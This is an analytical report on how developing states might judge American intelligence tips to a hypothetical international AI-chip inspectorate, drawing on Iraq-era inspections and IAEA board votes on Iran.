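# How developing states would receive American intelligence tips to an international AI verification body

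## What would an American tip to an AI inspectorate be, and who would judge it?

Researchers have proposed that states agree to limit the most powerful AI systems and let someone check that they comply. The checks would start with AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to build advanced AI models. Thousands of these chips work together for weeks or months to produce a model, in a computation called a training run. Engineers usually measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations. An AI inspectorate, which does not yet exist, would be an international body that checks what states do with their chips and training runs, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

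An international AI inspectorate, if one existed, would probably learn of some breaches the way the IAEA has, from a government whose spies had noticed something. A tip is information about a suspected breach that a government passes to the inspectorate from its own intelligence. A finding is the inspectorate's stated conclusion about whether a state has complied. The difference matters because the American intelligence services are among the strongest in the world, their most likely target is China, and many of the governments that would have to act on a finding remember what American intelligence claimed about Iraq.

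### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement. The channel was still a concept at that point, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The two sides had not settled who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report, and the US trade representative had said that chip export controls were not on the agenda. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that there was still no public information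 on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue would cover methods of testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he announced a narrower agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described no way to check that either side kept to it. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

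None of these arrangements is an early form of an inspectorate. On the incident channel, each government would warn the other about trouble with its own models, whereas a tip would be an accusation against someone else. Washington also has little appetite for anything larger. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi asked for coordination on safety. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought 193 member states to Geneva in the summer of 2026, and a scientific panel that reports to it. The Dialogue is a forum and the panel writes reports, but neither sends inspectors into data centres.

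### Why inspectors would need tips

Inspection normally begins with a declaration, in which a state lists its large data centres and what they are used for. Inspectors then check the list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed account of how this might work for AI, splits the job into checking whether the declared uses of AI chips obey the rules and checking whether there are undeclared uses.

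Inspectors would have a fair number of tools for checking a data centre on the list, although several still need years of engineering. They could re-run random segments of a training run to see whether the results match, tap the traffic between chips, or meter the electricity. A state that hid a secret training run on a declared cluster would have to explain why its chips drew more power than the declared work required.

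Inspectors can fit power meters only to buildings they know about. To find hidden sites, the inspectorate would have to track chips from the factory, rely on whistleblowers, or look for suspicious buildings from above. Baker and colleagues rate satellite images as only a supplement, since a determined state could put its data centre underground, under water or inside what looks like another kind of facility. Tracking is more promising for new chips than for the large stock already sold. A state that cheats will choose whichever route inspectors watch least well, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest check. If that check is the search for hidden sites, a foreign intelligence service may be the only party with a real chance of finding one.

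### What the proposals say about national intelligence

Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation without the others. It can work even when the suspected state refuses to cooperate. They would leave spying to national agencies, because states have spent decades building the capability and would face new risks if they authorised an international body to do it. They add that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. The drawbacks they list are that intelligence is adversarial, its effectiveness is unclear, and third parties find it hard to verify.

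Baker and colleagues suggest that a state with no serious intelligence service of its own could rely on a stronger state's. In an agreement that included the United States and China, a third country might trust each to watch the other, because each would have an interest in catching the other's violations.

That argument is good, but it covers only one of the two mistakes a third country has to worry about. American self-interest is a reason to expect that the United States would report a real Chinese violation, but not that every violation it reports is real. A government with a strong interest in catching a rival also has some interest in accusing it, and in reading doubtful evidence the harsher way. China would deny a true charge as firmly as a false one, so a third country could be fairly confident that someone is looking for violations and still not know which side to believe about a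 particular charge.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the race to build AI smarter than humans, would give third countries very little to decide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each of which would verify the other's compliance to its own satisfaction. Intelligence agencies would help to locate the world's existing AI chips. The draft also protects national technical means, an old arms-control term for a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and extends the term to cyber and signals intelligence.

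An Executive Council would run this coalition, with the United States and China as its only members at first, though it might admit others later. The council would approve challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspected sites, and make active decisions by consensus. Read literally, that rule would let China block an inspection of its own site. The council's membership would also leave developing states without a vote, at least at first. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join because of the two powers' influence, with economic sanctions among the tools available if inducements fail.

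Whether developing states would judge an American tip therefore depends on how the inspectorate is designed. They would if it had a governing board, a body of member states that votes on what to do with a finding. The IAEA's board has 35 members, drawn from every region.

### Following one tip

Suppose an agreement is in force, with an inspectorate and a 35-member board modeled on the IAEA's. The United States reports that China is keeping 20,000 undeclared AI chips at an inland site. China denies it.

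This would be a serious charge. Baker and colleagues aim their scheme at activity that uses thousands of chips over several months, so the site is well within its scope. Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. An H100 performs up to 989 trillion operations a second. If the hidden chips were H100s running at half their peak speed, they would do about 10¹⁹ operations a second and pass the limit in roughly 28 hours, while 16 chips would need four years. At 2025 prices the 20,000 chips would have cost about $600 million, so the purchase would have involved suppliers and invoices, and many people would know something about it.

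An American intelligence service will know more than it puts in a tip. It might have a source in a construction firm, or intercepted messages about a delivery. Telling the inspectors how it knows could expose the source, so they will probably receive less evidence than persuaded officials in Washington. The tip may also be wrong. According to 虎嗅网, CNN reported in September 2026 that an American military analyst had run information about a Chinese cargo ship through an AI chatbot, which produced a report of nuclear weapons parts on their way to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and saw that it was unfounded. The Pentagon would not comment. If someone had sent that report to an inspectorate, it would have looked like any other tip.

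The inspectorate's staff would next compare the tip with evidence they already held, such as China's declarations, chip makers' sales records and commercial satellite pictures of the site. They would be looking for corroboration, meaning supporting evidence that they obtained without relying on the government that gave the tip. This can be hard to judge, because an American ally that reports the same thing may be relying on the same source. A commercial satellite picture is better corroboration because, although the Americans told the inspectors where to look, they did not take the picture, and any board member can buy another.

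Photographs of a large building with cooling equipment do not show what is inside, so the inspectors would eventually ask China to explain, and then ask to visit. Baker and colleagues describe escalating responses to ambiguous cases: requesting clarification, investigating the site, demanding more intrusive checks, demanding a temporary halt to the machines, and imposing partial penalties. If China let the inspectors in, it would want to protect any secrets at the site. Baker and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Ben Harack and colleagues, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for the rather drastic option of physically isolating volunteer auditors so that they cannot carry secrets away. If China refused, the agreement could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt or as a breach in its own right. If China agreed after some weeks, there might be nothing left to see, because 20,000 chips,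 at eight to a server, fill 2,500 servers, which could be moved by lorry.

The inspectors might then report that they counted 20,000 undeclared chips, or only that China did not let them establish whether there were any. A sceptical government would find the second report much weaker, but it may be all that the inspectors can honestly write. Even a clear count would not show whether Beijing ordered the project or a company hid it from Beijing too.

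The board would vote on the finding. The IAEA's board counts only yes and no votes towards a majority. If the new board copied that rule and 15 of 35 members abstained, 11 yes votes could carry a resolution. Abstentions would therefore usually help the accuser by reducing the number of yes votes it needed.

Inspectors do not punish violators. The IAEA refers serious cases mainly to the UN Security Council, and if an AI inspectorate did the same, China could veto the Council's response. The consequences would depend largely on whether individual governments were willing to restrict trade in chips, impose sanctions or withdraw shared benefits.

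### The judges

"Global South" is a loose name for the developing states of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and it has no membership list. The Non-Aligned Movement (NAM) has about 120 members, mostly developing states. It began in the Cold War among countries that wanted to join neither bloc, and it issues joint statements in international bodies, including the IAEA. China is only an observer in the NAM, but it often works alongside the Group of 77, a larger coalition of developing states that negotiates mainly on economic matters.

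These states issue joint statements much more often than they vote as a bloc. The movement drafts its statements by consensus, so they tend to stick to points no member objects to, such as respect for sovereignty or the impartiality of inspectors. Members do not have to vote in line with the statements, and they have split on contested nuclear cases. They would probably split over China too. India, Vietnam and the Philippines are all members and have territorial disputes with Beijing. Other members depend on Chinese loans, buy their telecoms equipment from Chinese firms, or have no quarrel with China and do not want one. A joint NAM statement about the 20,000 chips would therefore be a poor guide to how the board would vote.

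### Four things that "reception" can mean

Whether these governments would "accept" the American tip is four separate questions, and one government can give different answers to them.

Officials in most capitals could not check for themselves whether the chips were there. They would have to judge the claim from an American assertion, a Chinese denial and their memory of earlier ones.

A government might think the chips probably exist and still object to inspectors using tips at all, because it believes an international body should not work from one member's espionage. Another might doubt this tip but accept tips in general, provided that the inspectors test them and China may submit its own.

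A government's vote is weak evidence of what it believes. A government that distrusts Washington could vote for the finding because it trusts the inspectors, who have counted the chips. Accepting the inspectors' finding and voting accordingly, whatever the source of the tip, is called deference. A government that privately believes the tip completely may still abstain because it has a loan to renegotiate with Beijing. The rules on how inspectors handle tips could also change votes without changing anyone's opinion of the CIA.

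The last question is whether a developing state would help enforce the result, which can matter far more than its single vote. Chinese companies rent computing power in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict their access to advanced chips there, AsiaOne reported. A country that hosts such data centres could vote for the finding while they go on renting to the same customers. It could also abstain and privately ask the operators to end the contracts.

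## What did Iraq teach developing states about American intelligence?

When American officials accuse China of hiding AI chips, many diplomats will think of Iraq, for two reasons. In the 1990s American agencies used UN weapons inspectors to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. In 2003 UN inspectors checked American claims about Iraq's nuclear programme and found nothing to support them.

A government could conclude from Iraq that it should not trust American intelligence. It could also conclude that independent inspectors deserve more trust than American intelligence, since they caught its errors. The second conclusion would be much less of a problem for an AI inspectorate.

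### How American agencies used UNSCOM

The Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991, after the Gulf War, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA handled the nuclear side. UNSCOM had no satellites or listening posts of its own, so it depended on governments for pictures, leads and technicians. *UNSCOM* (Jacobs, 1999), by a former chief inspector, calls the commission a UN intelligence organisation.

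Outside intelligence did help inspectors in Iraq. In 1991 they searched the country's main nuclear sites and found no sign of a weapons programme, but information from a defector then exposed a very large one. Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, reminded ministers of this at the UN Security Council's *4701st meeting* (2003). Iraq took four years to admit to UNSCOM that it had made biological weapons.

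In January 1999 American newspapers reported that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence in return. Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, described an operation under UN cover that tracked Saddam Hussein's movements and listened to the elite units that protected him. Two days later the Washington Post reported that the United States had intermittently monitored the coded radio traffic of Saddam's innermost security forces for nearly three years, using equipment that UN inspectors had secretly installed (article forwarded by Klevnas to a mailing list about Iraq).

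American officials replied that they had spied only to help the inspectors, according to Time. This was a reasonable defence of the radio monitoring, because UNSCOM suspected the same security forces of hiding weapons, but it does not cover a second operation, which the Post reported in March. American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment they installed and ran, and used them to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM did not know about the interception, and the information had nothing to do with its mandate, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*.

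UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied that his inspectors were spies. But confidants of Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, told the Post that Annan had convincing evidence that the inspectors had helped with the eavesdropping (press quotations collected by the Institute for Public Accuracy). An Iraqi ambassador said the reports proved that Iraq's grievances were justified (*UN must 'act firmly' on US spy charges*, The Irish Times), and he was largely right about the spying. Some UN officials worried that the affair would revive other members' suspicions of American intentions (Crossette 1999, *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*).

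UNSCOM never went back to Iraq. Its inspectors had left in December 1998, shortly before four days of American and British strikes, and Iraq announced that it would not readmit them, Inter Press Service reported. By the end of January 1999 the Security Council had approved a panel to work out how inspections might restart, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. The Council replaced UNSCOM with another commission, UNMOVIC, in December 1999, but Iraq kept inspectors out until November 2002. The spying reports gave Iraq a good argument for refusing to let UNSCOM return, though they did not cause the break, which came before them.

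American agencies would face a similar temptation with an AI inspectorate. One tool that Baker and colleagues consider is a device that would sit inside Chinese data centres and tap the traffic between chips. If American technicians built it, China could point to the antennas in Iraq and ask what else the device contained. A developing state with no opinion about the hidden chips might still think that a fair question.

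### What Powell told the Council

On 8 November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and sent inspectors back. Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, recalled in the Council's debate of 7 March 2003 that all 15 members had voted for it. Those members included Cameroon, Guinea, Mexico and Syria. Angola, Chile and Pakistan joined the Council in January 2003.

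Paragraph 10 of the resolution asked all states to give the inspectors any information they had about banned programmes. Developing states on the Council had therefore voted for a system that invited tips. Syria later said it had joined the consensus only after permanent members assured it that the resolution was not a pretext for war.

Powell presented the American case to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and described what defectors had reported. He said Iraq had between 100 and 500 tons of chemical agent and at least seven mobile factories for biological weapons. It had also tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes from 11 countries, which he presented as part of an effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. He called all this "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence", and added that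 he could not tell the Council everything the United States knew.

The ministers in the room could do little to check any of it. Powell admitted that the photographs were hard for the average person, including himself, to interpret. His account of the mobile factories rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer who said he had supervised one. Powell told the Council that three other sources had confirmed the story, but an inspectorate would not count that as corroboration, because all four accounts reached the Council through Washington. The engineer, codenamed Curveball, told the Guardian in 2011 that he had made up his story.

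### What the inspectors could and could not refute

One tip had already led inspectors to search an Iraqi nuclear scientist's home, where they found about 2,000 pages of documents. Powell credited intelligence for the find. Other tips did badly. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, reported his results to the Council on 7 March in *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*.

Several states had given the IAEA documents indicating that Niger had agreed to sell uranium to Iraq between 1999 and 2001. Both governments denied it. IAEA staff compared the documents' format, contents and signatures with those of genuine correspondence from Niger's government. They concluded that the documents were not authentic, and outside experts agreed.

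The CIA did not dispute this. Its internal note of 11 March, *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), records that a foreign government had supplied the documents and that the United States passed them to the IAEA in February, at the IAEA's request, with a warning that they might not be genuine. The inspectors needed only about a month to show that the documents were not genuine, and they did not have to learn any American secrets.

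The tubes took more work to investigate. Iraq said it wanted them for 81-millimetre rockets, but this did not explain why rockets needed such precise dimensions. The IAEA collected design documents, purchase records, committee minutes and samples, and interviewed the Iraqis involved. It found that Iraqi engineers had set the original tolerances before 1987 by measuring a small number of imported rockets. Their copies worked poorly, and a series of committees then changed the specifications. A team of centrifuge specialists concluded that the tubes were probably not meant for enriching uranium, and that Iraq was highly unlikely to have managed the redesign needed to use them that way.

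After 218 inspections at 141 sites, ElBaradei reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. Although he had just exposed a forgery, he said in the same report that he hoped states would go on sending the agency "actionable information".

UNMOVIC, however, had not been able to settle the chemical and biological claims. Straw pointed to its 167-page account of unresolved questions and said he had not heard one minister claim that Iraq was fully complying. France opposed the rush to war, but its foreign minister had told the Council on 5 February that the evidence suggested Iraq might have significant stocks of anthrax.

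After the invasion, an American-led team called the Iraq Survey Group searched the country. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It also found no stocks of biological weapons. The group's head, Charles Duelfer, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman.

Inspectors had refuted only the nuclear part of the American case when the war began, and were still working on the rest. Earlier, in 1991, inspectors turned out to have missed a real programme. They were good at checking specific claims about a document or a consignment of tubes, but could not easily show that a large country had nothing hidden anywhere. A tip that a particular building holds 20,000 AI chips would therefore be much easier for inspectors to check than a general warning that China is cheating.

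### How developing states responded

The United States, Britain and Spain wanted a second resolution to clear the way for war. They needed nine votes and could count on four, including Bulgaria's. Five members clearly opposed the resolution. The other six were undecided, and all were developing states: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. The sponsors needed five of those six votes, and both sides lobbied the undecided states hard.

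They also experienced American intelligence more directly. On 2 March the Observer, a British newspaper, published a leaked memo in which the US National Security Agency asked its British counterpart for help eavesdropping on Council members. The memo named all of the six except Mexico.

Their replies to Powell on 5 February were nevertheless polite. Angola called his information compelling, Mexico called it valuable, and Chile expressed concern at its gravity. Some of this was courtesy, as the space shuttle Columbia had broken up four days earlier and several speakers began with condolences. But they also treated Powell's evidence as help for the inspectors. Mexico said it would make their work more accurate, and Angola wanted the inspections strengthened.

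Pakistan's foreign minister, Khurshid Kasuri, was the most explicit. He said the Council should wait for the inspectors' conclusions, "positive or negative", because their report was the essential basis for judging Iraq. Cameroon asked other governments with information to hand it over, as the United States had, and wanted the inspectors to have time to verify it. Syria, which was not among the undecided, was less receptive. It said the material should go to the inspectors to establish the facts, and hoped that nobody would overwhelm them with unfounded claims.

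China took a similar position. Its foreign minister, Tang Jiaxuan, welcomed the American decision to share evidence and hoped that all parties would give what they had to the inspectors, according to the United Nations' *Briefing Security Council, US Secretary of State Powell Presents Evidence* (2003). China would find it awkward to argue now that international inspectors must never accept a tip from a foreign intelligence service, although it was not the accused state in 2003.

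These replies fit the view that developing states trust inspectors over American intelligence, but the ministers may instead have been avoiding a choice between backing a war and openly opposing Washington. Asking for more inspections was the easiest way to do that, whether or not they believed Powell. RFE/RL (2003) reported the day after his presentation that it had deepened members' unease about Iraq, but that key members still wanted inspections to continue.

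Chile's statement of 7 March is better evidence, because it came just after the inspectors had reported. Soledad Alvear, the foreign minister, had heard ElBaradei dismiss the Niger documents and could have used that against the Americans, but she did not mention the documents. She inferred from the two inspection reports that Iraq's cooperation was still inadequate, said this deeply concerned Chile, and asked for rigorous inspections with a deadline. Chile was willing to accept the inspectors' findings against Iraq, but it still opposed using force before every peaceful means had failed.

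The sponsors withdrew their draft on 17 March without a vote, so there is no record of how the six would have voted. On 19 March, with the war about to start, Pakistan's ambassador still said that everyone agreed Iraq should meet its obligations (Akram 2003, *Statement of Ambassador Munir Akram, Permanent Representative of Pakistan*).

### What the Non-Aligned Movement agreed

The NAM held its summit in Kuala Lumpur between Powell's presentation and ElBaradei's report. An early draft condemned American aggression, but Arab governments disagreed among themselves, and officials replaced the phrase with "war against Iraq", according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Foreign ministers debated the wording for three days, according to the Jamaica Observer's *After three days of debate, foreign ministers say no to Iraq war* (2003).

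In their *Statement concerning Iraq*, adopted on 25 February 2003, the leaders of the Non-Aligned Movement opposed war and unilateral action. They welcomed Iraq's decision to let inspectors return, called on Iraq to keep complying with Resolution 1441, and asked that disarmament lead to the lifting of sanctions. They did not name the United States or say whether they thought its intelligence was right.

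The movement works by consensus, so its silence proves little. The statement also cannot be a reaction to the forgeries, because the summit ended ten days before ElBaradei told the Council about them.

Countries outside the Council also spoke in its open debates. According to United Nations summaries, in February a speaker whose country chaired the Islamic Summit noted an "overwhelming demand" to give inspections more time, and in March at least one speaker from outside the Council supported the American, British and Spanish draft.

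### Which lesson lasted

The Iraq war does not appear to have turned developing states against inspection itself. By September 2003, six months after the invasion, searchers had found no stockpiles, and the IAEA's board was considering Iran, a member of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM). On 8 September the Non-Aligned Movement (2003) told the board that it commended the agency's extensive verification work in Iran and fully supported its efforts to resolve the remaining questions. It encouraged Iran to be fully transparent. It also wanted the matter settled by dialogue within the agency, perhaps as a precaution against another Iraq.

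A second piece of evidence is that developing states still had confidence in ElBaradei after he contradicted Washington over Iraq. When the Bush administration tried to deny him a third term in 2005, it found almost no support, and the IAEA's board, including its developing-state members, reappointed him by consensus. European governments also wanted him to stay, so developing states were not alone in opposing Washington.

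A sensible foreign ministry could accept both lessons, since a government that fully trusted American intelligence would have little need of inspectors to check it. Distrust of the Americans matters to an AI inspectorate if it spreads to the inspectors who use their tips. This happened with UNSCOM, where American agencies had worked inside the inspection system. In 2003 the inspectors received American material but were free to reject it, and publicly did. Most of the undecided states treated the inspectors' judgement as decisive.

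The inspectors' report did not stop the 2003 war, and that left a different worry. Syria had voted for Resolution 1441 on an assurance that it was not a pretext for war, and five months later American troops were in Baghdad. A developing state may reasonably worry about what its vote for a finding will later be used to justify, even if it believes the finding. Nobody expects an invasion of China over AI chips, so the worry should be milder in that case, but the prospect of sanctions could still raise it.

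Officials still invoke Iraq. On 22 June 2025, after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, Russia's ambassador to the UN, Vassily Nebenzia, reminded the Security Council of Powell's presentation. Russia has its own reasons for doing that, and its speech is little evidence of opinion in Jakarta or Nairobi. The developing states' own statements date from 2003, and most of the people who delivered them have left office. Their successors would plausibly also look to the inspectors first, but that is an inference. An American official who brings a tip about Chinese chips should expect someone to mention Powell, and will have a better answer if the inspectors have already checked the tip themselves.

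## How have developing states voted on nuclear cases that began with outside intelligence?

After Iraq, the longest record of how developing states respond to foreign tips concerns Iran. Iranian exiles, American officials and Israeli spies have supplied accusations for the IAEA's inspectors to check, and the agency's board has voted on Iran 14 times since 2005. No more than three developing states have voted against any of these resolutions. They abstain much more often, and total abstentions have ranged from one to 12. In the latest vote, in September 2026, about as many developing states supported the resolution as abstained.

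Iran is far weaker than China and had little power to punish states that voted against it, so these votes probably overstate how many states would vote against China. They are more useful for judging whether developing states object to evidence because it began as another country's intelligence.

### From documents to uranium dust

Iran's agreement with the IAEA requires it to declare all its stocks of certain nuclear materials and the facilities that handle them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). An undeclared uranium store in Iran is therefore much the same kind of breach as an undeclared building full of AI chips would be in China.

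The Congressional Research Service dates the agency's investigation of secret Iranian work to 2002. That August, an exile group publicly named two hidden nuclear sites. Inspectors followed up and learned that Iran had concealed work on enriching uranium for about 18 years. When the board voted in 2005, its members could rely on the inspectors' findings rather than the exiles' claims.

The "alleged studies", the IAEA's name for a set of documents that the United States gave it in 2005, were harder to check. The documents were reportedly copied from a laptop taken out of Iran. They described converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning the nose of a missile, which together looked like preparations for a nuclear warhead. Iran called them forgeries. The inspectors could compare them with what they already knew about Iranian engineers and purchases, but they had no laboratory test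 to settle whether an electronic file was genuine. The governments that supplied the documents also refused to let the agency give Iran copies of all of them, so Iran had to answer charges based on documents it could not read in full.

More than ten states had contributed information by November 2011, when the agency told the board that it found the material credible overall. In December 2015, ten years after the American tip, the agency issued the "final assessment" mentioned in *Iran's Nuclear Program* (Kerr 2023). It concluded that until the end of 2003, Iran had made a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear explosive.

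In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of Iran's archive of its nuclear weapons work. That September Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, told the UN General Assembly about a second warehouse, at Turquzabad on the edge of the city, and urged inspectors to go there. They went in February 2019 and took environmental samples, wiping surfaces with cloth so that laboratories could examine the dust for single particles of uranium. The samples contained processed uranium.

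Inspectors later found such particles at other undeclared sites. In June 2022 the IAEA's board expressed "profound concern" about three of these sites (Iran International, *IAEA Resolution Critical Of Iran Passes Overwhelmingly*, 2022). Ynet reported that Iran had not given technically credible answers about the uranium since 2019. In its resolution of 12 June 2025, the board also accused Iran of "sanitizing locations". Two weeks earlier, the agency had concluded that three of four sites belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s (Jones, *IAEA says Iran not complying with nuclear obligations*, 2025).

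The inspectors had thus used an Israeli tip to gather their own evidence. The June 2024 resolution, reprinted in USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), relies throughout on the particles and the director general's conclusions, and does not mention the Israeli archive. A government could therefore vote for it without having to trust Israel's claims.

An AI inspectorate would find it hard to detect past activity from physical traces, as nuclear inspectors did in Iran. Iran had finished the suspicious work before 2003 and cleaned up afterwards, but dust still revealed it 16 years later. If China moved 20,000 chips out of a building, the chips would leave no comparable trace.

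More recent votes have concerned Iran's refusal to let inspectors in, which the IAEA knew about without outside intelligence. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025 (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). The IAEA estimates that before the attacks Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). The inspectors cannot say how much of it survived.

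### What the Non-Aligned Movement objected to

On 12 September 2003, four days after commending the agency's work in Iran, the Non-Aligned Movement objected to the terms of a new board resolution that gave Iran until the end of October to cooperate. The movement thought that the deadline would tie the agency's hands, that some of the demands went beyond Iran's legal obligations, and that "unrestricted access" needed a legal definition. It also said it had full confidence in the director general. None of its objections were about where the information had come from.

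The movement's position was broadly the same nine years later. In September 2012, KUNA, the Kuwaiti news agency, reported that the movement had declared its confidence in the professionalism and impartiality of the IAEA's staff, called the IAEA the sole competent authority for checking whether Iran met its obligations, and warned other states against "undue pressure or interference". The movement also regretted that Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and so escaped the inspections its neighbours accept.

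Iran, itself an accused state, had just taken over the chair of the movement and may have helped write the joint statement, which its ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, read to the board. On the same day, 31 of the board's 35 members voted for a resolution critical of Iran. These must have included most of the movement's members on the board, despite the joint statement.

The movement had doubts about the alleged studies, too. In statements around 2010, it cited the agency's admission that it had limited means of authenticating the documents, and asked the governments that supplied them to let the agency show them to Iran. In 2012, according to KUNA, it made a similar request for Syria, asking Israel and any other state with relevant information to give it to the agency and authorise the agency to share it with Syria.

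Those are requests for more intelligence, on fairer terms. If the movement had thought that inspectors should never use a foreign tip, it would probably not have urged Israel to hand one over. The demand to share everything with the accused is still a serious obstacle for an American agency with sources to protect. An official in Washington could reasonably see it as a polite way of making tips impossible, and Iran, as chair, may well have seen it that way too.

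### The board's votes

The board normally adopts resolutions by consensus, as RFE/RL noted in 2005, so a vote shows that some members disagree. The votes are closed. The Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005) describes that year's country votes as confidential and known from leaks, and the totals for recent years come from anonymous diplomats. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2005) and *IAEA* (2006) list how every member voted in the two early cases. USIP's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) gives a second account of the November 2024 vote.

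| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | What the board did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | 22 | 1 | 12 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Iran Watch |
| February 2006 | 27 | 3 | 5 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Iran Watch |
| June 2022 | 30 | 2 | 3 | Called for answers about uranium traces | Iran International |
| November 2022 | 26 | 2 | 5 | Called the need for answers essential and urgent | USIP |
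| June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Repeated the demand and asked Iran to readmit barred inspectors | USIP |
| November 2024 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Requested a comprehensive assessment | USIP |
| June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance | Jones |
| November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Asked for an account of uranium and bombed sites | Davenport |
| June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Demanded full information and access | Ynet |
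| September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | Murphy |

The table omits votes in 2009, 2011, 2012 and June 2020, when between 25 and 32 members voted for.

About a third of the board's 35 seats change hands every year, so a drop of five votes in the "for" column may only mean that five supportive governments left the board, rather than that any government changed its mind. The resolutions also had different purposes. According to *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran* (Mandl, 2025), the main purpose in November 2025 was to renew and adjust the agency's instructions to report on Iran. Five months earlier, the board had made a formal finding against Iran.

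Some comparisons are still useful despite these problems. Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen all abstained on the September 2005 resolution against Iran and voted for the one in February 2006. India voted for both, under heavy American pressure. China and Russia also moved from abstaining to voting in favor, which must have made it easier for cautious governments to vote against Iran. Those governments would not have the same cover in a case against China, because China would be leading the opposition.

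The June 2022 vote is therefore a better guide. Thirty members voted in favor even though China and Russia voted against, and only India, Libya and Pakistan abstained. Developing states can evidently vote against China's wishes in large numbers when the accused is a third country.

Two years later, support had fallen from those 30 votes to 20. The inspectors had withdrawn nothing, and the particles were still unexplained. The text had not become much harsher either, since the board made no formal finding of non-compliance until June 2025. Rotation of board seats explains part of the fall, but probably not all of it. Brazil and South Africa, which hold seats almost every year, presumably voted in favour in June 2022, since they were not among the abstainers, but both abstained in June 2025. Worsening relations between the West and many developing countries over the war in Gaza may be part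 of the explanation. Support for these resolutions fell even though the inspectors' evidence stayed at least as strong, so an AI inspectorate could also lose votes without making any mistakes.

### June 2025, country by country

PanARMENIAN's *Armenia abstains from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) lists how each member voted on the finding of Iranian non-compliance. Argentina, Colombia, Ecuador and Morocco voted for it, along with 15 governments from Europe, North America, East Asia and elsewhere. Burkina Faso joined Russia and China in voting against. Algeria, Armenia, Bangladesh, Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, India, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Thailand abstained. Paraguay and Venezuela had no vote.

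The abstainers include five of the world's eight most populous countries, and friendship with Iran is a poor explanation for their votes. Iran's friends tend to support it openly. A year earlier, China, Russia, Belarus, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela and Zimbabwe had signed a joint statement with Iran against the resolution then before the board, USIP reported. They called the resolution a provocation so soon after Iran's president had died in a helicopter crash. None of the ten developing states that abstained had signed the statement.

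A government could also have abstained in June 2025 for reasons unrelated to whether it believed the inspectors. The United States and Iran were about to hold a sixth round of talks in Oman. Britain, France and Germany were threatening to bring back UN sanctions if diplomacy failed, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog censures Iran*. A formal finding might have wrecked the talks or strengthened the case for sanctions, and a government could avoid responsibility for either outcome by abstaining.

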